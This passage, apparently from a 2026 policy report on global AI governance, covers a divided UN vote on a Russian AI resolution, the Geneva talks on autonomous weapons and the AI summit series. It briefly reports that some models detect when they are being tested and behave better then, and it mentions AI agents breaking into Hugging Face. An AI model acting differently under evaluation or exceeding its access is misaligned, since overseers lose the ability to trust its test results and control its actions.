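- warn against a few countries and companies monopolising AI;
- support linguistic and cultural diversity and "digital sovereignty", a state's control over its own digital systems;
- call for the protection of human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

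None of these points would require anyone to test a frontier model or report an incident. The draft is useful evidence about how governments divide on AI, but a state's vote on it might not show what that state thinks of limits on training.

The committee approved the text by 79 votes to 57 on 24 November, the date Russia's UN mission gave in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47. The higher figure is probably right, since it brings the total to 183 delegations, the same as for a text on sand and dust storms in that press release. But EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution, so it may have copied one number into the wrong place.

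The draft's 79 supporters make up about 41 percent of the UN's membership, and on either count more delegations opposed it or abstained than supported it. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, read the result generously when he said that most delegations did not believe the arguments of countries trying to delay important decisions.

A committee only recommends a resolution, and the full Assembly planned to consider this one in December. Some headlines wrongly reported that the Assembly had already adopted it. The same states vote in the committee and the full Assembly, so a very different result would be surprising.

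Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ*. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay were among those against. EconoTimes reports the reasons that several delegations gave:

| Delegation | Vote | Reason or comment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
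| Ireland, for the EU | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process too early |
| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Against | Objections were mainly procedural |
| United Kingdom | Against | The text did not have consensus |
| Mexico | For | Governments should respect the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secured funds to take part properly in the next Dialogue |

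### Substance, sponsorship or procedure

Governments had agreed on AI resolutions much more easily in 2024. That March, the Assembly adopted a US-led text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and more than 120 other states backed it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). In July it adopted a Chinese text, also without a vote. This text urged the world to help developing countries gain access to AI, and 140 states supported it, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The Russian draft asked for much the same access as the Chinese one, but 57 states voted against it.

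A change in American policy explains part of the difference. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the scientific panel, although the UN Secretary-General had chosen the candidates and no rival power had sponsored the list. The American objection appears to be mainly about substance, so the United States would probably not have supported the Russian draft even if another country had sponsored it.

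The same explanation does not work for the Europeans or Japan. In February, America's allies in Europe and Asia voted alongside Russia and China to appoint the panel, as The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports. Only two states voted against it then, but 57 voted against a text supporting the same panel nine months later, so the others must have objected to something besides the panel itself.

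The EU objected largely to the timing. The separate process Ireland had in mind was probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. The second Dialogue's co-chairs are to prepare an input to that review, and a resolution in November 2026 would settle some of its questions before they had consulted anybody.

RAPSI's account of the negotiations supports this reading. Delegations accused Russia of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the first Dialogue, and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Only the complaint about open source is clearly about substance. Governments had never approved the summary's wording, so Russia could not expect everyone to accept parts of it in a resolution.

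The effect of Russia's sponsorship is harder to assess, because none of the objections EconoTimes reports mentions it. Many Western governments would be reluctant to give Russia a diplomatic success after its invasion of Ukraine, and a procedural objection would let them refuse politely. Several of them also voted no when they could have abstained over procedure, which is suspicious. But the procedural concern was not just an excuse, because Mexico raised a similar point about mandates and still voted for the draft.

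The committee voted on 12 of the 13 texts in the same press release, and on nine of 12 in another that week, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). The size of the minority is therefore more informative than the fact that there was a vote. Only three states opposed the trade resolution and only three the one on sand and dust storms, with the United States among them both times.

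A neutral facilitator might have reduced that minority. Russia coordinated the negotiations on its own draft, so the same delegation was collecting objections and campaigning for the text. Russia says it removed the most contentious provisions and took up suggestions from several regional groups, but its critics had to trust it to judge which concerns mattered. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, who had no draft to defend, had brought governments to consensus on the same two bodies in 2025. A similar pair could have proposed a short text welcoming the first Dialogue and left everything else until after the second. The United States might still have called a vote, but the EU and Canada would have had much less to object to.

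### What each group wants

Governments at the UN have fairly clear priorities on AI, even though they rarely state them this simply:

| Government or group | Main aim | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Freedom for its companies to develop AI | Rejected global governance and opposed the Russian draft |
| China | Access to technology and a say in the rules | Asked for cross-border cooperation and supported the draft |
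| EU and Britain | Rights and safety rules | Sought common rules or company transparency, and opposed the draft |
| Russia | National control, with talks only among governments | Wrote the draft |
| Many developing countries | Technology, training and money | Divided |

These priorities do not predict votes well. The Russian draft offered access to technology, which is the first priority of the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 members. Yet even if every vote in favour came from the group, more than 50 of its members did not vote for the draft. Zambia, whose ambassador had co-facilitated the Compact, wanted secured funding to attend the Dialogue and did not get it. Paraguay, like the United States, opposed both the panel and the draft.

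The vote also divided potential coalitions. LaForge and Orr would like middle powers, including India, Japan and Brazil, to require safety tests before admitting AI products to their markets. India and Brazil voted for this draft, while Japan voted against it. The three could still cooperate on testing, which is a different subject, but whoever organises that can't assume they will act together.

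The blocs divide differently on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia both opposed two resolutions on the subject in November 2025. One of these, on AI and international security generally, passed by 166 votes to 5. The two governments usually disagree at the UN, but both wanted to keep the Assembly out of their military affairs. The Russian draft of 2026 avoided this problem by excluding military uses, as the 2025 resolution on the Dialogue had done.

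Many votes depend on particular terms, which is encouraging for a facilitator. A travel fund could meet Zambia's objection, for example. But most of the states that abstained have no frontier developers, so winning them over would make an agreement more legitimate without bringing many more frontier models under it.

China has also been building its own forum. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai. States normally have to ratify such a treaty before the organisation can operate fully. Far fewer countries signed the treaty than the 79 that voted for the Russian draft, even though many of those 79 want the technology that China could offer.

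The organisation could help China provide training and models without first winning a UN vote. The United States is courting many of the same countries through its exports. A country can accept help from both, and may well get better terms because they are competing. But each supplier may bring its own standards, which would make it harder to agree later on a common test for dangerous capabilities.

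### Whether progress needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House in March 2026, concluded that better summits and clearer principles would not overcome divisions like these. They argued that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. A crisis could make progress possible by forcing governments to decide quickly, weakening vetoes and making coordination look like a solution. They do not want a crisis, and they acknowledge that past ones have not reliably led to good governance.

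They support the argument with examples from past crises. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 led to international safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and new rules for banks. After the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, governments strengthened their national cyber authorities. They cite the response to COVID-19 as a warning of how badly coordination can go. They find that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems. They therefore recommend giving AI safety institutes formal emergency roles and preparing ways to shut down a dangerous model.

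The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 were a small test of this argument, and they helped to get governments' attention. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues had described AI as a peripheral concern for decision-makers but expected that to change within two years. By September, 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The Security Council held its session, 22 leaders published their call for control of frontier models, and Washington obtained a voluntary accord from six companies.

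However, the incidents did not soften American opposition. Kratsios had told the Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he took essentially the same position. The main progress was in the narrow talks with China about incident warnings, which is at least consistent with the idea that danger makes rivals more cooperative.

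The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, governments had no comparable agreement on AI incidents, and even the mechanism between the United States and China was not working in mid-November. In 1986, governments could negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed for almost three decades. AI has no equivalent body, so the slower response fits the claim that institutions have to exist before the crisis.

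Defenders of the argument can reply that the summer's incidents were too small to test it, since they did far less damage than a nuclear disaster or a banking collapse. But Wilkinson and colleagues name loss of control over an AI system as one possible crisis, and the July attack was a mild case of that. If people dismiss every incident that doesn't produce an agreement as too small, no incident could ever be evidence against the theory. One remedy would be to specify in advance how serious an incident has to be. The trigger conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues already want governments to define for their domestic emergency powers could set that threshold.

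The historical argument is also open to doubt, since cases chosen because a crisis occurred can't show how often governments reach agreements without one. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for instance, states banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had put them there. Governments also adopted the AI resolutions of 2024 and 2025 without a disaster, though these called for much less.

A crisis could also make cooperation harder. If an agent built in China broke into an American power grid, Washington might treat it as an attack and speed up its own programme, even if Beijing called it an accident. In the worst cases of lost control over an AI system, governments might not have a chance to negotiate afterwards. This is why Scher and colleagues want limits in place before anyone trains a system that could escape control.

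The argument is persuasive in its more modest form, which is that a crisis can make governments willing to act, but they need something ready to adopt. Incident reporting is a good candidate, because company leaders, the panel's co-chair and China have all asked for something close to it, and the United States has discussed it bilaterally. Officials could agree now on what a report should contain, such as the model involved, the systems it reached and whether it is still running. They could then try the format on the July attack, since the panel has already published an account of it.

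## The talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss weapons that can find and attack targets without a human operator. These talks are a useful test of the methods described so far, because governments have spent more than a decade seeking consensus on a use of AI in which several of them want a military advantage. However, the talks do not deal with frontier AI safety, and a treaty would probably not limit how companies train general-purpose models.

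### From informal meetings to a draft text

In 2013 the members of the CCW asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Three meetings took place between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW's review conference, which meets every five years, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Any member of the convention can take part and the experts speak for their governments, so the name is a little misleading.

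In 2019 governments agreed on 11 guiding principles, which did not require any country to give up a weapon. The principles confirmed that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for using them.

Many governments wanted the next review conference, in December 2021, to open negotiations on a treaty. Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted that a treaty was needed, as Nezavisne novine's *Diplomate u Ženevi bez dogovora o ograničenju robota ubica* reports. Russia did not want to commit itself in advance, and the United States preferred a non-binding text that would clarify existing law, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Switzerland, speaking for a group that included Germany, Brazil and South Africa, complained that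 some countries were abusing the consensus rule.

The group of experts received ten more days of meetings in 2022 and a vague mandate. ICRC (2021), a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross, called the decision a missed opportunity and said the mandate gave the group no clear direction.

The parties wrote a more specific mandate in November 2023. Russia objected to the presence of observers, so the parties held their entire annual meeting informally and negotiated the outcome behind closed doors, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* describes. The mandate gave the experts until the 2026 review conference to write the elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". Supporters of a treaty could use this wording to draft something resembling one, while opponents could say that they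 had not agreed to do so. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wrote in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the mandate was far from a negotiation.

| Year | What the parties asked for |
|---|---|
| 2013 | A discussion of "the questions related to emerging technologies" |
| 2021 | "possible measures" |
| 2023 | "a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | An instrument, with advice on whether it should be binding |

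Each mandate brought the experts closer to writing a treaty without committing any government to accept it. Governments that rejected binding rules were more willing to work on what the rules might contain, so the chair could continue that work during a deadlock. However, moving from the first row of the table to the last took 13 years.

### How the chair built the rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group of experts from 2024 to 2026. During its second session he proposed a "rolling text", a draft he would keep revising as delegations commented. He based it on states' proposals and the group's earlier work, and divided it into "boxes" by subject. The method resembles Carter's use of a single negotiating text at Camp David.

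Minor and Moyes (2025), in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE ‘rolling text’ on autonomous weapons*, argued that the draft gave states a chance to agree on rules even though they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The draft also gave supporters something definite to endorse. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025, 2026), 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and by August 2026 more than 70 had expressed readiness to negotiate, 66 of them CCW parties. Campaigning and the spread of these weapons in current wars may explain some of the increase.

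The formal sessions were far too short for line-by-line drafting. The group had 30 days over three years, or about 180 hours at six hours a day. If the 128 parties had shared that time equally and nobody else had spoken, each would have had about 84 minutes in total. In den Bosch therefore did much of the work between sessions. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the last session's opening, gives his calendar for the final year:

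| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2–6 March | Delegations discuss the rolling text in a formal session |
| 7 April | The chair circulates his summary of the session |
| 5 June | He circulates a revised text, now without boxes |
| 19 and 22 June | He consults the parties |
| 24 June | He consults observers |
| 7 July | He puts the June text into a draft final report |
| 11 August | He circulates additional suggestions in a separate document |
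| 14, 18 and 25 August | He consults the parties on the suggestions |
| 31 August – 4 September | Delegations hold their final session |

The August suggestions left the draft report unchanged, so delegations could try out new wording without giving up the version they already had, much as they could with a non-paper. Because everyone's positions were well known, the chair, in den Bosch, skipped general debate at the start of the last session and went straight to the suggestions.

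He also kept the group away from the dispute over a treaty. In March he said that he would stick to substance until the end and leave the next step to the review conference, according to a United Nations transcript. If he had asked delegations to settle the legal status of the text first, they would probably have spent the 30 days on that question.

Outside organisations were consulted, but usually separately from states. An online meeting in May 2025 brought states and observers together, a change that Varella (2025) welcomed in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia accepted the observers only conditionally, and warned at the final session that its consent to the rules of procedure would lapse if non-governmental groups accused any state.

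Some delegations were unsure what the paragraph describing an autonomous weapon covered. To avoid reopening the text, in den Bosch also read his understanding of the paragraph into the record on the last day. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning the attack have chosen themselves, such as one particular formation of vehicles. If they name only a type of target, such as tanks, and the system picks which ones to hit, the description covers that system.

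Türkiye then put its own reservations on record, and in den Bosch, the chair, "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets delegates work past a deadline without formally missing it. The delegates adopted the report by consensus that evening. In den Bosch later thanked his "Friends of the Chair", but did not name them or say how much they had drafted.

### What happened to the words on human control

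Delegations disagreed throughout the talks about how much control a person must have over an autonomous weapon. Many states and campaigners wanted "meaningful human control". Russia accepted that humans should have control, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. The phrase in American military policy is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is easier to reconcile with a weapon that picks its own target after a commander launches it.

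The chair's formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", used words from both sides. He submitted a background paper on the phrase in 2025, but delegations were still debating its meaning that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The Red Cross supplied wording on a weapon's "critical functions" for a related passage, and delegations discussed this wording on the last day of the session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

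The version of 18 December 2025, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gave the formula some content. It stated that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to comply with international law, and listed measures that states should take to ensure it:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
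- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission without human intervention;
- make sure that it can be deactivated in time;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Under these measures, a commander might send a drone to attack radar stations in a marked area for two hours, with a way to switch it off. If states followed the last measure literally, they could not use the drone against soldiers. But the list used "should", so a state could ignore the measures without breaking a rule, even if the text later became part of a treaty.

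Delegations still disagreed about the text. At an informal consultation on the December version, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that don't allow this kind of control, and some participants regretted the loss of earlier language on predictability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) urged states to keep every element that supported meaningful human control.

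The report the group adopted left out some of the December text. A week later, members discussed the result at a preparatory meeting for the review conference. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France listed subjects that still needed work, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, which the December text had covered.

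By then, both Türkiye and the United States were referring to "control and human judgment". The phrase leaves out "context-appropriate", and in this order "human" describes only the judgement, so a government could argue that software may provide some of the control. Türkiye and France had both joined the same consensus, but they described the outcome differently. Türkiye said the words created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control, while France said the report reaffirmed human control over autonomous systems.

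The late deletions show a weakness of the method. The December text began with the rule that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The rule made it safer for delegations to accept a paragraph provisionally, but it also let any of them reopen that paragraph in the final week. The others then had to choose between a weaker report and none, and after three years of work most preferred the weaker report.

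Still, the United States praised the report for describing autonomous weapons in a way everyone could accept, which it said had "long eluded us". The group had also agreed on wording about prohibitions, risk reduction and accountability. In den Bosch's work between sessions probably deserves much of the credit, since governments' positions on a treaty had changed little.

### The review conference of November 2026

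Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the review conference open negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The proposal had wide support, but it needed consensus. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that 163 states had voted in October for a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it and nine states, including China, abstained. In Geneva, about 100 states supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press. That is 78 percent of the CCW's parties, not far below the 84 percent of UN members that voted for the resolution.

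The main military powers had already shown at the September meeting what they would resist. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. India asked for more time to deliberate, and China wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. The United States was more flexible about the group's work, suggesting more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical issues, but it continued to reject binding rules.

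The conference opened on 16 November and stopped before noon. Russia objected to letting observers take part, including the European Union, which it accused of "irresponsible behaviour", according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Rússia atrapalha negociação na ONU para regular armas autônomas*. With no consensus on an agenda, the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, moved to closed-door consultations. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own weapons in Ukraine. The dispute used up time that delegations needed for the mandate, and procedural disagreements also kept the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the convention.

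Ambassador Thöni led the search for a compromise himself. Peru's ambassador chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons and had promised in September to consult delegations and regional groups beforehand. News reports from that week mention no separately appointed facilitators or friends of the president.

A diplomat involved in the talks said that by Friday only one delegation still actively opposed opening negotiations, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026). Participants identified Russia as the main obstacle. Governments also had to settle how long the work would last. In October the United States had suggested five years, but campaigners wanted one.

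The talks ended early on Saturday, 21 November. Thöni explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the parties chose the verb "elaborate" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The experts will elaborate an instrument over two years and then recommend whether it should be binding. The compromise seems to have addressed a different objection from each side. Russia avoided a formal negotiation, the United States avoided a commitment to binding rules, and the treaty's supporters got a much shorter timetable than the Americans had proposed.

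Thöni's own government, Switzerland, had said in September that its aim was a legally binding instrument. The result fell short of that, so there is little sign that he steered the conference towards the Swiss position.

### Progress or delay

Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the outcome a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Nakamitsu acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026, but said a binding instrument was still possible. Their argument is reasonable because Russia and the United States have now agreed that experts should develop an instrument, and the experts can start from the elements that every party accepted in September.

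The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity, as it had in 2021. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times. Austria had warned before the conference that another mandate for discussion would not settle anything the experts had left open in their final week.

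The verb "elaborate" is weak evidence of progress, because the 2021 mandate also used it. The change from "possible measures" to an instrument matters more because it gives the group a document to finish. But the wording was vague enough for ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) to report that the parties had opened formal negotiations, a phrase that some delegations had refused to accept.

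Postponing the decision on legal status lets governments that oppose a treaty help write clear rules, and they may find the finished rules less threatening than they feared. But a government can also accept strong wording because it expects the text to remain voluntary, then try to weaken it when others propose to make it binding. Türkiye has said that it accepted the word "must" in the report only where it reflects a state's existing obligations, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. If Türkiye holds to that position in 2028, it alone could block a recommendation for a treaty.

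On balance the outcome is progress, but too little to answer the complaint about delay. Campaigners say that armies in some conflicts have already used drones that can strike targets independently. By 2028 more armed forces will probably have bought such weapons and trained with them, which will make a ban harder for them to accept.

### Leaving the consensus forum

After the failure of 2021, Stop Killer Robots proposed that willing states start elsewhere and bring others in gradually, as with landmines, according to Evenimentul Zilei's *„Roboții ucigași” sunt la orizont*. Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, again cited the agreements on landmines and cluster munitions in November 2026.

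Both precedents began with disappointment in the CCW. In 1996 its members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. They negotiated it in Oslo, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and refused the exceptions the United States wanted. That December, 122 governments signed it. Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions after the CCW failed to agree on a mandate in 2006, and governments adopted a treaty in Dublin less than two years later.

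The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty. Members still destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the stigma influenced some countries that had not joined. The United States, for example, hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades, although it agreed in 2024 to supply them to Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they felt threatened after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Any arms treaty that binds a country but not its most dangerous neighbour could lose members for the same reason.

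A separate treaty can also make a later compromise harder. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW agreement on cluster munitions that was weaker than the 2008 treaty but would have covered large stockpiles outside it. About 50 states opposed the agreement because it would have permitted weapons that the treaty banned, and the talks failed. Their concern was understandable, but the countries with the largest stockpiles remained without new limits.

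Autonomous weapons are probably harder to control by treaty than landmines. A mine is a recognisable object, and its victims are evidence that someone has used it. A drone may look the same whether it needs a person's approval to attack or attacks by itself, and a software update could remove the need for approval. Governments would therefore find violations harder to detect, and those with hostile neighbours would have more reason to stay out of a treaty. Armed forces also understood the military value of mines well by the 1990s, whereas they still expect autonomous weapons to improve.

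Supporters could instead take the text to the General Assembly, where a majority can call a treaty conference. When Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, the Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The United States voted for that treaty but has voted against negotiations on autonomous weapons. Russia and Israel also oppose negotiations, and China abstained, so a treaty might begin without most of the leading developers of these weapons.

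The 163 votes in October do not show that 163 governments would leave the CCW. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations", and did not take over the work itself. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere. South Korea, Japan and Britain also preferred to keep the talks in the CCW, with the major military powers taking part.

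Panama raised a less drastic option, Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of parties can call a conference on a new protocol. This could start negotiations despite a few objections, but delegates would probably return to the custom of consensus when adopting the result.

Governments that want a treaty could use the next two years in the CCW and agree among themselves on a date for taking the text to the Assembly if others block it. Russia has called discussion in another forum counterproductive, which suggests that it wants to keep the subject where it has a veto. The prospect of losing that veto might make it more flexible, but only if it believes that South Africa and other reluctant supporters of a treaty would leave the CCW.

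## AI summits and declarations among willing states

Since 2023, governments worried about frontier AI have gone ahead without those that disagree. At a series of summits, the host has offered an opt-in declaration, and governments that disliked it have not joined. Campaigners tired of the CCW's vetoes want willing states to do something similar on autonomous weapons.

### How a host makes a declaration

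The host decides whom to invite, chooses the themes and writes the first draft of the declaration. Each invited government names an envoy, often called a sherpa, who shows the draft to ministries at home and sends back changes. The exchange usually takes months. Envoys try to finish the wording before the summit, because leaders and ministers spend only a day or two together. Britain published the declaration of the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, on the opening day, before most of the discussions had taken place.

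The host of an AI summit works largely as a facilitator, but has an option that a UN chair working by consensus lacks. If one government rejects a paragraph that 50 others want, the host can keep the paragraph and lose that government's signature. However, a declaration on frontier AI is worth much less without the United States, so American objections still carry weight.

Hosts also have their own interests, and nobody expects them to set these aside. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, a French Foreign Ministry memo called for ambitious international work on trust in AI, including on the most extreme risks. President Emmanuel Macron then used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* complains that the 799-word final statement dealt more with economic opportunity than with the safety measures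 of earlier summits. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the summit and was to host the next one, stressed that AI must not leave the global South behind, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*.

The summits' names followed the hosts' priorities. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". Tallberg found that governments chairing EU talks steered results towards their own preferences, and a summit host has more freedom to do this because it also chooses the guests and the subject.

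Each AI summit has a new host, and the series has no permanent secretariat. If one host promises a piece of work and the next is less interested in it, no official is responsible for following up.

### Four summits compared

| Summit | Who signed | Notable absentees | Promise on frontier safety | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia, which Britain did not invite | To identify shared risks and support a scientific report | The International AI Safety Report; British and American safety institutes |
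| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | China, which took part but did not sign | To propose shared risk thresholds and link national institutes | A network of institutes; companies' own thresholds, but no shared ones |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China and India | United States and Britain | Nothing new; the statement recalled earlier commitments | Large investment announcements |
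| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Voluntary cooperation on secure and trustworthy AI | Company pledges to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages |

Sources differ on how many signatories the Paris summit declaration had. The Brussels Times reports 58 countries, while tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą* reports 61 signatories. The higher number may include organisations such as the EU.

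The number of signatories roughly tripled from Bletchley to New Delhi, while the promises on frontier safety became weaker. One would expect this of opt-in declarations, since a host can attract more governments by asking less of them. But four summits are too few to prove that this is why the promises weakened, and the change of American government between the second and third summits may also have contributed.

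CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety that campaigns for binding red lines, sharply criticised the New Delhi text in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*. The chakras in the title are the seven working groups through which India prepared the summit. CeSIA noted that 145 professors in Germany had just called for binding safety rules and an international agreement, argued that parts of the industry also wanted a binding framework, and asked why the governments had still produced such a weak text. India probably wanted wide support, and backing from professors and companies could not commit the United States or China.

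### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Olson reports that a British spokesperson complained that the declaration lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance". The British government also cited the national interest.

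Vance's reason does not seem to fit the text, which regulated nothing. Olson suspects that the United States refused out of fear of China, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model the month before. The United States may also have disliked where the statement's support for work at the UN would lead. In the French version, which the Gendarmerie nationale published, participants reaffirmed their wish to launch the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel. President Trump had been back in office for three weeks at the time, and a year later his administration voted against appointing that panel.

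Britain objected to the substance of the Paris text. At the Bletchley summit, which Britain had hosted, governments talked mainly about dangerous models, but the Paris text covered them in part of one paragraph. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, told Olson that ambiguous pledges were a step backwards for international and technical cooperation.

Better drafting would probably not have persuaded both Britain and the United States to sign. The detail that might have satisfied Britain would have made the statement look more like regulation to the US government. France could have dropped the references to the UN to please the Americans, but many of the other signatories wanted them. France therefore published the statement without the signature of the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers.

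### What became of Seoul's thresholds

The most specific promise of the summit series came in Seoul, where ministers said they would define thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without proper safeguards, and develop proposals before the Paris summit. One hypothetical threshold is "The model can guide a person without laboratory training through most steps of making a dangerous virus." If governments agreed on that wording and on a test for it, they could compare results across countries.

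Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a parallel promise in Seoul to publish the level of risk they each considered intolerable and what they would do if a model approached it. About a dozen companies later published such policies.

The governments did not do their part. In the Paris statement, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits but set no thresholds. Olson thought the statement should have included a deadline for binding international law and clearer capability levels for triggering audits.

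The plan lost support when it passed to a host that cared more about investment and the United States stopped backing this kind of text. Researchers also disagreed about how to measure dangerous capabilities, and nine months was a short time to settle the matter. As a result, each company sets its own threshold, usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed it, and can rewrite it later.

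### The work between summits

The summits' more lasting results came from experts and officials working between meetings. This is effectively inter-sessional work, although no treaty body directs it.

Governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific assessment of advanced AI. His team produced an interim version for Seoul and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before Paris. The second edition, the International AI Safety Report (2026), came out on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Many of the governments that negotiate summit declarations therefore had a chance to comment on the evidence beforehand.

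Some of the report's findings are directly relevant to what an agreement could require. Some models can now tell whether they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly. A treaty that permits a model until auditors object would therefore rely on tests that such a model might pass by behaving more safely than it would in real use. The report also found that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons, and that an AI agent placed in the top 5 percent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition.

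The report leaves policy to governments, which makes it easier for rivals to contribute but limits its effect. The second edition appeared 13 days before the New Delhi summit opened, so ministers had time to quote it, but envoys had too little time to rewrite a declaration to reflect it.

The network of national AI institutes began with a statement of intent in Seoul. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. Officials first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have since run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model, in different languages or on tasks it carries out as an agent. Small choices in test setup changed the results.

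Chance also affects results. Suppose two institutes each put 200 randomly chosen questions to a model that would answer 60 percent of all such questions correctly. The standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

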